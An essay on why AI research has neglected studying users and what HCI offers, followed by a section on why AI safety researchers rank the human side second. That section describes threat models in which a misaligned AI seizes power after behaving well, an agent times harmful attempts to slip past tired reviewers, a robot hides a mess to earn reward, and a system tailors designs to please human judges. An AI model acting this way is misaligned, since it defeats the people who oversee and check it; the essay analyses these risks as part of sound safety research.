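# Why AI development has been slow to study the people who use AI, and what human-computer interaction research offers

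## How artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction became separate fields

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and the design of systems based on those findings. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. Although both fields deal with computers and intelligent behaviour, and often share a university department, they have had little to do with each other for most of their history.

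AI researchers commonly test a model by comparing its answers with a key, whereas HCI researchers commonly sit with people and watch them use it. Suppose a developer runs a language model on a thousand medical exam questions and reports that it got 90 per cent right. A man with chest pain then uses the same model at home. He describes the pain but leaves out the tablets he started taking last week. The model offers two explanations, and he settles on the less worrying one. A researcher sitting beside him would learn what he typed, what he took the answer to mean and whether he rang a doctor, none of which the exam score measures.

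Machine learning means building a system by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. A language model is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers, like the exam questions above, which developers use to compare models without involving users. Human factors is an older engineering discipline that fits equipment to the people who use it, typically trained operators such as pilots. Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend or in line with their values. A mental model is what a person believes, rightly or wrongly, about how a system works, what it can do and when it fails. A user model is what a system represents about its user, such as goals, knowledge and preferences.

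### Mathematicians and psychologists

*AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) gives a detailed account of the split. Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who had spent years inside or alongside AI groups at MIT, Microsoft and elsewhere, found the separation puzzling. Researchers in both fields even claim the same founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

His explanation starts with how researchers in the two fields were trained. AI came out of mathematics and engineering, while HCI came out of psychology. Alan Turing, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other early AI researchers began as mathematicians, and they chose problems that suited mathematicians, such as proving theorems and playing chess and checkers. These problems involve applying a small set of exact rules repeatedly to a small set of objects. To a logician, ambiguity suggests a mistake. HCI researchers consider ambiguity normal in human affairs,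 and they hold that nobody can design a complicated interaction from formal rules alone, so designers have to test their work on people early and often.

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, best captured the AI side. Grudin quotes him as saying that "[The goal] was to get away from studying human behavior" and to treat the computer as a tool for certain classes of problems. Grudin's "[The goal]" replaces the words "whatever revolution there may have been" in McCarthy's (1988) review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy was answering a contributor to that book who had described Dartmouth as a revolt against the prevailing way of studying human behaviour. He replied, from memory some thirty years later, that he had not criticised anyone's way of studying human behaviour because he had not considered it relevant,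 except as a clue to how a machine might do a task. He added that only Newell and Simon had studied human behaviour at all.

The famous line is a retort in an argument about history, so it is weak evidence that AI's founders set out to exclude people. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) did offer a theory of people, of a sort, speculating that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules.

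This story has another problem as an explanation of why AI researchers neglected users. McCarthy set aside the human mind as a model for the machine, but studying the mind is different from studying the people who use the machine. An AI researcher could copy human reasoning closely without ever watching a user. (Newell did eventually study users. In 1983 he, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran published *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, which popularised the field's name.) AI's mathematical origins explain fairly well what its researchers came to accept as evidence, but they don't show that anyone considered studying users and decided against it.

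### Licklider's interim

One of the funders of early AI, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, had thought hard about the user. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he argued for a close partnership in which a person and a computer would each do what the other did badly.

His evidence was a log he tried to keep of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he had to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours putting the data into comparable form. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that one person was a poor sample, but the log still suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the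 hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare cases that no program covered. The computer would do the routine work in between.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from existing systems that engineers had tried to automate fully. People in those systems did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, and were there, he wrote, "more to help than to be helped".

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. To avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines might one day do most of the thinking alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines could not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The case for working on the human side was therefore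 temporary from the beginning, and he did not know how long it would hold.

In 1962 Licklider took charge of the computing office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which funded AI laboratories generously. Funding for Project MAC at MIT, which included AI research, started at $14 million for 1963 and passed $20 million a year by the end of the decade, in 2009 dollars. McCarthy gave Licklider much of the credit for ARPA's support of AI. Grudin finds it ironic that a psychologist who doubted the grand vision of AI did so much to finance it. ARPA also funded work that interactive computing needed. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 history column in Communications of the ACM, lists computer graphics and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, among the agency's early successes.

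### Forecasts, sponsors and the see-saw

AI researchers' forecasts made cooperation with HCI researchers harder. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would then reach genius level by teaching itself for a few months. HCI researchers at the time were working on screen layouts, command names and text editors. If Minsky was right, this work was a waste of effort, because an intelligent machine would soon be able to do it.

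The pattern returned in the 1980s, when AI researchers and journalists announced that people would soon be talking to their computers. This implied that research on any other way of using computers was largely pointless. At MCC, an American research consortium with a large AI programme, some HCI proposals failed because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

Grudin treats the forecasts as hyperbole, and their dates were plainly wrong. The inference that AI researchers drew from them is harder to dismiss, because work on fitting the present machine to its users will soon be obsolete if a much more capable one is close. Whether one is close has to be judged afresh each time, and the failures of 1970 and 1985 become weaker evidence against it as the machines improve.

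Money and time scales also separated the fields. Governments were AI's main sponsors and customers, and they could wait years for results, though they eventually lost patience. The part of HCI that Grudin describes, which grew up around the CHI conference, drew on companies that sold to a mass market and wanted something they could use soon. AI research ran on expensive machines, while CHI researchers were interested in machines cheap enough for ordinary people to own, and especially in "discretionary" users, who can stop using a program they dislike.

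The American and British governments paid for a good deal of research on how people coped with early speech systems and expert systems (programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules). Few of those users had chosen the technology, so the work went to human factors specialists, who trained their subjects, ran controlled experiments and used statistics to detect small effects. CHI researchers paid AI little attention, partly because they preferred quick tests with a few first-time users, which are good at exposing large problems. They also tended not to study a technology until it was coming into wide use. Graphical interfaces had existed since the early 1960s, but by Grudin's account CHI turned to them only after the Macintosh succeeded in 1985.

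Grudin's boldest claim is that when AI declined, HCI grew by taking up the resources that AI lost. His clearest example is from 1960, when enthusiasm for AI had dipped and managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for two very large computers. They gave access to a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, who built Sketchpad, the first graphical user interface. Grudin sees the same pattern in the mid-1970s, when a critical government report by the mathematician James Lighthill hurt British AI and ARPA ended its large speech programme, while Xerox, IBM and Bell Labs formed influential HCI groups. He sees it again around 1990, when attendance at the main American AI conference fell from more than 4,000 in the late 1980s to under 2,000 in 1991, while computer science departments were hiring HCI staff.

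The supposed freeze in AI research in the 1970s is doubtful. Membership of the AI group within the ACM, the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Cuts probably did hurt a few elite laboratories, but members of those laboratories later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, which may be why the whole field is remembered as frozen. The later slump is not disputed in this way, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, treats it as the real "AI winter".

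Some of Grudin's own facts also fit poorly with the idea that HCI grew when AI declined. ACM's HCI group formed in 1982 and the Macintosh brought computer scientists into it in 1985, both during an AI boom. In the early 1990s, when AI was short of money, the National Science Foundation moved much of its Human Interaction budget to AI topics. Cheap personal computers would explain most of HCI's growth without any transfer from AI. The two fields did compete for students and prestige, and perhaps that was enough to strain relations, but there is little evidence that HCI relied on people and funding that AI had lost after 1960.

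The market for expert systems collapsed around 1990 because, according to Communications of the ACM, most companies could not build up the skills to use the software well. Companies had bought the systems to depend less on scarce human experts, but then had to hire new experts to maintain the systems. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, the best-known success story, had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. The division between AI and HCI had also extended to teaching by then. A 1991 model curriculum treated them as separate subjects, with nine lecture hours each.

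### Winograd changes sides

Terry Winograd's 1971 thesis program, SHRDLU, took typed English commands about a simulated table of coloured blocks and replied sensibly, even to questions about its own actions. Textbooks reprinted its dialogue for decades, but Winograd later said that the dialogue followed a careful script and that the program was never robust, even in its tiny world. He gave up AI research for software design and HCI because, according to Colorado College's *Terry Winograd ’66*, he had come to think that the aim should be to make computers better at working with people, not to replace people with computers.

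In 1986 Winograd and Fernando Flores published a book attacking what they called the rationalistic orientation. Roughly, this is the belief that one can describe a situation in a formal model and work out the right action, or the right system, from the model. In a note titled *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), McCarthy wrote that he would gladly defend the rationalistic orientation if Winograd had bothered to present some of the attack. He conceded that some of the book's examples were a problem for existing formal methods, but thought better ones would deal with them.

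Winograd (2006) noted in *Shifting viewpoints* that people usually describe AI and HCI as holding opposite views of how humans and computers should interact. He argued that a deeper contrast, between a rationalistic approach and a design approach, runs through both communities. A designer in this sense doubts that any model will capture enough of the situation, and so builds something, watches people use it and changes it. By this division, an HCI researcher who predicts a user's keystrokes from a formula has more in common with McCarthy than with an HCI colleague who takes the design approach. This corrects Grudin's account of AI and HCI as two separate camps, and it means that adding HCI researchers to an AI project does not by itself change how the project treats its users.

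### Direct control or delegation

A debate held before two conference audiences in 1997 had already shown that the sides were not neatly divided (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*). Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which the user points at things on the screen, sees the effect at once and can undo it. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act for the user without waiting for a command.

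Shneiderman emphasized responsibility above all. He argued that people are willing to answer for the results of their actions when they understand the display and can predict what those actions will do. He showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. His team first took some odd lines in the plot for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found a group of drug arrests, all from one county on one day. Shneiderman argued that nobody could have programmed an agent to look for that pattern, while a person can see it in a tenth of a second.

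Maes answered that this kind of control was no longer enough. The web changed constantly and had no tidy structure to display, its users had no training, and they had more to keep track of every year, so busy people would at some point have to delegate. One of her group's agents would sell a second-hand CD for its owner, asking $12, accepting no less than $9, and waiting most of two months before lowering the price. She cheerfully accepted the charge that agents make people ignorant, saying that she didn't know how to fix her car and wouldn't want to, even with a perfect interface for the job.

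Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the debate's billing suggested. Maes said that agents complement a good interface rather than replace it, and that users must be able to understand an agent and take back control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", as in a car engine, provided that what the user saw stayed predictable. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had deliberately chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm, because she expected it to be very hard to make agents that were always right. Shneiderman warned that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped.

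An accident at the second debate supported Shneiderman's argument. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the debate with that camera, and nearly every picture came out blurred. He didn't know that it focused on whatever was in a small central area, which in his shots was a poster behind the stage. The camera worked as designed, but Wexelblat's mental model of it was wrong, and nothing in the design corrected it. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as the user, and the manufacturer for the poor feedback.

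Shneiderman also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic, and he begged the audience to test their systems on real people doing real tasks. Maes, whose agents had come out of AI, agreed that researchers in her field had learned "the hard way" to attend to understanding and control. Yet Shneiderman, although he came from HCI, wanted a theory that would predict how long a given user takes to learn a given task, which is a rather rationalistic ambition by Winograd's standard.

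### The convergence Grudin expected

Contact between the fields never stopped entirely. In 1977 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a study of language understanding by a group that included Winograd and the psychologist Donald Norman. In the 1990s researchers working on recommender systems published in both fields, and Eric Horvitz presented machine learning work at CHI, along with principles for mixed-initiative design, in which a person and a system share control of a task. Researchers with these interests could also meet at a conference on intelligent user interfaces. But little of this work reached the main conferences of either field, and Grudin counts few researchers who really worked across both.

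Grudin nevertheless wrote in 2009 that closer contact was "all but inevitable", because computing had become cheap enough for machine learning to run on ordinary PCs and through browsers, and CHI researchers study whatever ordinary people are starting to use. His article should be read with some caution, since he calls it a social history and says that history has more to do with choosing a perspective than with being right or wrong. His account of HCI is mostly about the CHI community, with less attention to human factors and information systems. In 2008 he had also joined Spaulding, Jameson and colleagues in proposing a CHI workshop on the gap between the fields, in *Usable Artificial Intelligence*, and his effort to bring them together gave him some reason to see them as converging.

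By 2026 half of the forecast has clearly come true. Neural networks revived AI in the 2010s, language models reached ordinary phones and browsers, and HCI researchers began studying them, as Grudin's reasoning implied they would. In *What is (H)CI*, Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues (2026) describe a new field of human-AI interaction, with work on trust, reliance and user control. They also ask whether increasingly autonomous AI will make human participation "optional, or even obsolete", a question Licklider left open in 1960. They are five graduate students proposing a ninety-minute workshop, so the paper is only weak evidence of the mood among HCI researchers. The other half of the forecast was that AI researchers would pick up HCI's skills as their products came to need better interfaces. Cheap hardware gave them less reason to do so than it gave HCI researchers to study AI, because a developer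 can release a model to millions of people without having watched one of them use it. Watching users also has costs that running a benchmark avoids.

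## The case for improving the model before studying its users

Many machine-learning researchers think developers are right to skip user studies. A better model helps all of its users at once, whereas a study of how people cope with the current model may be out of date by the time it is published. They base this view on the history of AI methods, how fast researchers in a field with shared tests can learn, and the expectation that AI systems will eventually do whole jobs without a user.

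### The bitter lesson

AI researchers who built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs have repeatedly lost to rivals who used more general methods and much more computing power. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives four examples. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Twenty years later, researchers succeeded at Go by combining search with programs that learned by playing themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition run by DARPA (formerly ARPA), some entrants used what they knew about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, but they lost to entrants whose statistical models did far more calculation. Vision researchers eventually replaced their hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes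 with neural networks.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers usually plan a project as if the available computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to do better. But computing gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it is available soon after a typical project ends. The built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping, and finally gets in the way because it has made the program too complicated to benefit from the extra power.

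Sutton calls the losing approach "human-centric", by which he means programs that copy how researchers believe they themselves think. He does not discuss users, so the essay is not a verdict on HCI, though the term can make it sound like one. His argument applies to users only by analogy. Suppose a designer adds a form that makes people spell out the background to a medical question, because the model tends to answer without it. The form is human knowledge added by hand, and it becomes useless once a model asks for the background itself. The analogy works well for fixes like this, which make up for a weakness in the current model. It is little help in deciding whether to find out what users need, because that concerns what a general method should aim at.

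### Scores that anyone can check

Sutton credits computing power for the progress, but the Stanford statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that machine learning sped up because its researchers combined three practices. They publish their data, publish code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in challenges, each with a public dataset, a fixed measure of success and a public ranking.

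Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher who hears of a new result can run the same experiment within minutes, change one part of it and see whether the score goes up. If it does, others copy the change and look for the next one. The score reduces a whole research contribution to a single number, which gives many researchers who don't know each other a clear target to beat. Donoho thinks this loop mattered more than any particular technique, and that some other method could have been central if neural networks had not been.

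Researchers were competing on shared tests before the current AI boom. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA made this the norm in the late 1980s through what became known as the Common Task Framework, which moved researchers from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete problems with scored results.

Donoho argues that losing any one of the three practices blocks the process, and his example of a field without common data is clinical research on human subjects. The problem is worse in studies of people talking to a model. Suppose a team publishes a thousand conversations between patients and a chatbot. Another team can't rerun them with a newer model, because that model would give a different first answer and the patient would then type something else. The second team has to recruit new patients, while a team working from a fixed list of questions can score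 its model the same afternoon. Researchers who care about patients may still prefer the list because it lets them learn faster.

Some critics accept that benchmarks speed up research but doubt that they lead it in a good direction. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises the work of Koch and Peterson, who describe benchmark culture as a scientific monoculture. They partly blame it for the rapid disappearance of several other methods after about 2014, since benchmarks favour models that improve reliably with scale. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) adds that the winner often depends on which test set researchers use, and that small random variations can outweigh a reported gain. These faults are serious, but researchers could correct all of them without studying how people use models.

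### Findings that expire

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 48 extremely hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In late 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of them, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent in 2026. By September 2026 the score was 98 per cent, according to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, which also reports 99.9 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

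OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, at the midpoint of the rise in scores, showed no sign of an advantage from this. It solved 55 per cent of the problems that Epoch AI had kept back and only 25 per cent of those that OpenAI could see.

If a team had set out in late 2025 to study how mathematicians work with GPT-5 Pro, it would have watched them for some months and written up when to distrust an assistant that fails on seven out of eight very hard problems. Before the paper was through peer review, the leading model would have been failing on about one in fifty of them. Much of the advice would have been wrong, however careful the team had been.

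None of these tests involves a user, so the scores show that models can improve greatly on these tasks without user research. They don't show that users' results improved nearly as much, or how much developers learned from their customers in the meantime.

Some developers go further and regard the user as a temporary part of the system. If the aim is a machine that does the whole job, research on how people and machines share it will become obsolete, as a 1950 study of how to instruct lift attendants would have. Licklider partly accepted this in 1960 when he called the partnership he proposed between people and computers an interim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a more recent version in March 2025 when he predicted that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code. The argument assumes that models will become able to do the whole job and that little of the job consists of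 finding out what somebody wants.

### What machine-learning papers praise

Published research gives some idea of how far these priorities have shaped the field. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and identified 59 values, meaning qualities that the writers presented as desirable.

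| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Sixty-eight of the papers mentioned no social need that the work might serve, and only four argued rigorously for a connection to one. Ninety-eight did not mention any harm the work could do. Over the same decade, the share of papers with corporate funding or authors rose from 45 to 79 per cent.

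The study covers influential papers from before the chatbot era. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose the most cited ones, so their results do not describe the average paper. Readers agreed only moderately on the values in a given paper, although they agreed well on which values were most common overall. The study also did not include a count of user studies. Some papers, such as one on a faster way to solve a class of equations, can reasonably leave users out.

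Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the work to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022, and included usability among the ten values they looked for. They found that AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, which is similar to what Birhane and colleagues had found. They detected the values with word lists, a method that Birhane and colleagues had tried and found likely to miss anything expressed subtly. They may therefore have undercounted usability, but it is reassuring that two such different methods led to similar top values.

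Two counts give more direct evidence of how often AI researchers involve people in their evaluations. Explainability researchers try to show why a model gave a particular answer, and because explanations are meant for people, user studies should be common in their work. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) found them in only 11 per cent of the papers it surveyed, while 56 per cent claimed to test whether the explanation was faithful to the model. The survey left out HCI venues, where user studies are more common. In research on generating long texts, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that the number of papers had grown over the last year while the share using human evaluation had fallen.

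These counts show the pattern but don't explain it. Researchers would write papers like these whether they had thought hard about Sutton's and Donoho's arguments or had only learned what reviewers like.

### The reply from collaboration

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan say they think economic incentives and the culture of computer science have biased the field towards automation. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but reject the idea that AI has an inner logic that leads to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the usual way of evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision) also steers researchers towards automating tasks.

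Unger and Narayanan's best point is that working with people poses technical problems that researchers who aim at automation tend to ignore. One is building "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in halfway. These agents are hard to build because training data rarely records how work gets done. A thousand finished Renaissance paintings don't include the sketches and revisions behind them, so a model trained on them may produce a new painting but cannot guide a person through making it. Programmers have left public records of every change to their code, but lawyers and doctors have left nothing comparable.

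Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents learned to produce finished programs directly as machine code that nobody can read. Programmers in that world could not correct or extend an agent's work, and the agents would replace them instead of helping them. Unger and Narayanan think most other professions are heading for that situation.

Another problem is speed. An agent may score well, but if it takes twenty minutes to answer each question, users can't have a conversation with it. At best, they can delegate work to it.

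Neither proposal conflicts with the bitter lesson, since a developer could pursue both with general methods, more data and more computing power. (Companies are already gathering records of how people work, though often to automate that work, as Unger and Narayanan admit.) The two link to a position paper, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), that makes the point about the bitter lesson directly. Its thirteen authors include some of the people who built SWE-bench, a leading benchmark for coding agents. They don't object to scaling, but they ask what the field is scaling towards, and they don't expect training for autonomy to produce good collaborators automatically. Their example is the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when OpenAI trained its model on people's judgements of its answers. The example is fair, and it shows that the bitter lesson is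 no reason to ignore what users want. It also shows that a model can learn a good deal about people through a general training method, without anyone observing them in person.

Donoho's argument is harder to answer. Wang and colleagues concede that studies with people are slow, expensive and difficult to reproduce, and they propose substitutes, including automatic measures of how readable code is, simulated users, and data collected from ordinary use. They report that the coding company Cursor learned from more than 400 million accept-or-reject decisions a day that the timing of a suggestion matters as much as its content, which no benchmark of finished code would have revealed. But such data belong to the company with the customers, so an outside group cannot download them and try to beat the result.

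Wang and colleagues also define quantities that researchers could compete on. One is verifiability, the expected agreement between a user's verdict on an agent's work and the correct verdict:

V = E[A(s, y)]

Here s is the user's judgement, y is the true one, and A scores how well they match. If a user approves everything, their judgements are right as often as the agent is. V is therefore 0.6 with an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time and 0.95 with one that is right 95 per cent of the time, even though the user checks nothing in either case. A developer could therefore climb this ranking just by improving the model.

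*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) identifies validating such proxy measures at scale as the biggest challenge in bringing HCI methods to AI. It proposes benchmarks that score a person and an AI system as a team, in the hope that competition will then drive progress. This would extend Donoho's recipe to include people. His argument holds until researchers have a test of this kind that is cheap to repeat and hard to game.

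Wang and colleagues offer some evidence against the view that findings expire as models improve. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real problem report from a software project and runs tests to check its patch, the proposed change to the code. Patches that pass tend to be longer than the ones human programmers wrote, so reviewers have more to read. The extra length has little to do with how many problems a model solves, and it has grown in newer models. Wang and colleagues also had two language models compare the passing patches with the human versions. Both models found a difference in what the code does in 57 per cent of cases, and these differences were more common in patches from recent models.

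So at least one nuisance for users has persisted through several generations of models. The evidence is indirect, though, because no programmer took part in the comparison, and a difference from the human patch need not be a mistake, since the problem report may have allowed either version. To answer the objection fully, someone would have to show that a finding from a study of users still held several models later. Making working steps legible and responses quick seem likely to remain problems, because people's need to follow the work and keep up a conversation doesn't change with each release.

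Wang and colleagues argue that AI will continue to need users, because somebody has to decide what the code should do, however much of it agents write. Many of those decisions, they argue, depend on taste, an organisation's habits or facts that only one person knows, so people's work moves from writing code to specifying and judging it. This is a good answer to anyone who expects people to vanish altogether, but a weaker one to someone who expects them only to make a short request at the start and glance at the result. The tools that Wang and colleagues cite as a sign of lasting demand for assistants also mostly date from 2025, when agents could do much less alone. Unger and Narayanan reply that full automation is a choice and often a poor one. But a developer who has chosen full automation and expects to achieve it soon can agree with them that steps should be legible and responses quick,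 and still spend the money on the next model.

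## Why many safety researchers put the human side second

Many AI safety researchers study users no more than other AI researchers do, even though their goal is to stop AI systems from causing harm. Besides worrying that findings about users will expire, they think the worst dangers would be much the same however users behaved. A few have also argued that an AI system becomes harder to check as it learns more about people. Not every safety researcher accepts these arguments, and who joins the field and where they publish may also be part of the explanation.

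### Protection that doesn't rely on users

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), two scenarios have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In one, people deliberately misuse AI, for instance to make a biological weapon. In the other, a capable system whose aims differ from its developers' acts abruptly to gain power, perhaps after a long period of good behaviour that kept anyone from correcting it.

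A study of ordinary users would reveal little about either scenario, because it would observe a system that is still behaving well, and typical users when the danger comes from a very untypical one. A good average result would not be very reassuring either. If people who review an AI agent's work caught 99 per cent of its harmful actions, that would be excellent for a minor harm such as a badly worded letter. But if the agent makes a hundred attempts at something catastrophic and needs to succeed only once, the chance that reviewers stop every attempt is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and an agent that could tell when reviewers were tired would do better. Researchers who fear this scenario therefore want protection that works even when nobody is paying attention.

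The field's early technical agenda had a similar emphasis. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, with turning philosophers' worries about superintelligence into engineering problems. *Concrete Problems* describes five, which can be illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase on its way to the dirt (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess to get credit for cleaning it (reward hacking). It might poke a wet mop into a socket while learning (unsafe exploration), or fail in a building unlike the one it trained in (distributional shift). The fifth problem is how to train the robot well when people can check only a little of its work (scalable oversight). This is the only one of the five in which people have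 an active role, as supervisors whose time is scarce.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts the remedies in 1,780 safety papers into eight groups. The largest covers robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. Others include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), monitoring, containment and learning goals from people's judgements. Human-computer interaction is not one of the eight, although it is one of the nine groups used for AI ethics papers.

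Safety researchers' own statements also partly fit the threat argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that researchers and organisations tend to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Many named takeover by a misaligned AI as the main threat, but more of them disputed such standard views than McLean had expected. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, and 17 people are too few to give a reliable percentage. Critics of the field describe its outlook in similar terms. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate people, a danger that would come from the machines' abilities and not from how anyone used them.

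The threat argument is a good reason not to make users the last line of defence, but a weaker reason to ignore people altogether, because developers and testers still have to judge whether a protection works and may get it wrong.

### The case against systems that model people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a different argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. They urged caution about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, in ways that rely on "human models". By this they meant anything a system learns about what people want, approve of or do. Examples include a user model and a program that predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome.

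The main worry was about checking the system's work. An AGI might, for example, design a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers could test it on invented cities first and find that the designs look sensible and come with good arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant would be more willing to go ahead with the real city if the AGI knew a lot about transport and little about people. If it has also learned what people approve of, a design may look good because it is good or because it suits the judges, and the judges can't easily tell which.

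Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 of every 100 designs are good, and that 18 of those 20 look good to the people checking them. The chance that a good-looking design really is good then depends on how many of the bad ones also look good:

P(good | looks good) = good designs that look good / all designs that look good

| System | Good designs that look good | Bad designs that look good | Chance that a good-looking design is good |
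|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little about people | 18 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 18/34 = 0.53 |
| Has learned what pleases people | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 18/82 = 0.22 |
| Has learned what pleases people, and designs better | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45/85 = 0.53 |

A system that has learned what pleases people wins approval for 82 designs in 100, up from 34, although no more of its designs are good. The check has become nearly useless, since 22 per cent of approved designs are good, compared with 20 per cent of all designs. A developer who tracked only approval would mistake this for a great improvement.

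The bottom row shows the other side's best answer, which is that knowledge of people may also help a system design things that people need. In this example, that knowledge would have to raise the share of good designs from a fifth to a half just to make approval as trustworthy as it was before. Kumar and Garrabrant offered no data on whether real systems gain that much.

They described the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody aims at it. For example, if a student studies only past tests instead of the subject, their score increasingly reflects skill at tests rather than knowledge of the subject. Keeping human models out of a system would not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject flawed designs and then debug the system will tend to end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. But engineers step in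 only occasionally, while a system with a human model can fit every design to its audience.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that human models make bugs more dangerous. If a programming error reverses a system's goal, the result is worse when the goal was about what people value than when it was about puzzles. A small change could also turn a system that understands people well into one that manipulates them, because the same knowledge shows which mistakes they are likely to make. And if a system's goal is to satisfy human values, an outsider could coerce it by threatening those values. More speculatively, they worried that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they thought this last possibility added little risk.

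They acknowledged several difficulties. It isn't obvious how to get anything useful from a system that knows nothing about what people want, even if it can prove theorems brilliantly. Supposedly neutral tasks also contain clues about people, since a transit system is for passengers and a puzzle has a designer. Written specifications usually leave out something people care about, and nobody knew how to fill the gaps automatically without modelling people. Human thinking may also be the best thing to copy for some jobs. They did not consider their arguments decisive, and asked only for more practical work on systems without human models.

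Some safety researchers asked for more work that avoids human models because there was so little of it. Nearly all the practical safety proposals of the time included a human model, including debate between AI systems with a human judge. The case against human models was a minority view among safety researchers, so it can't explain why the field as a whole has done so few studies of users.

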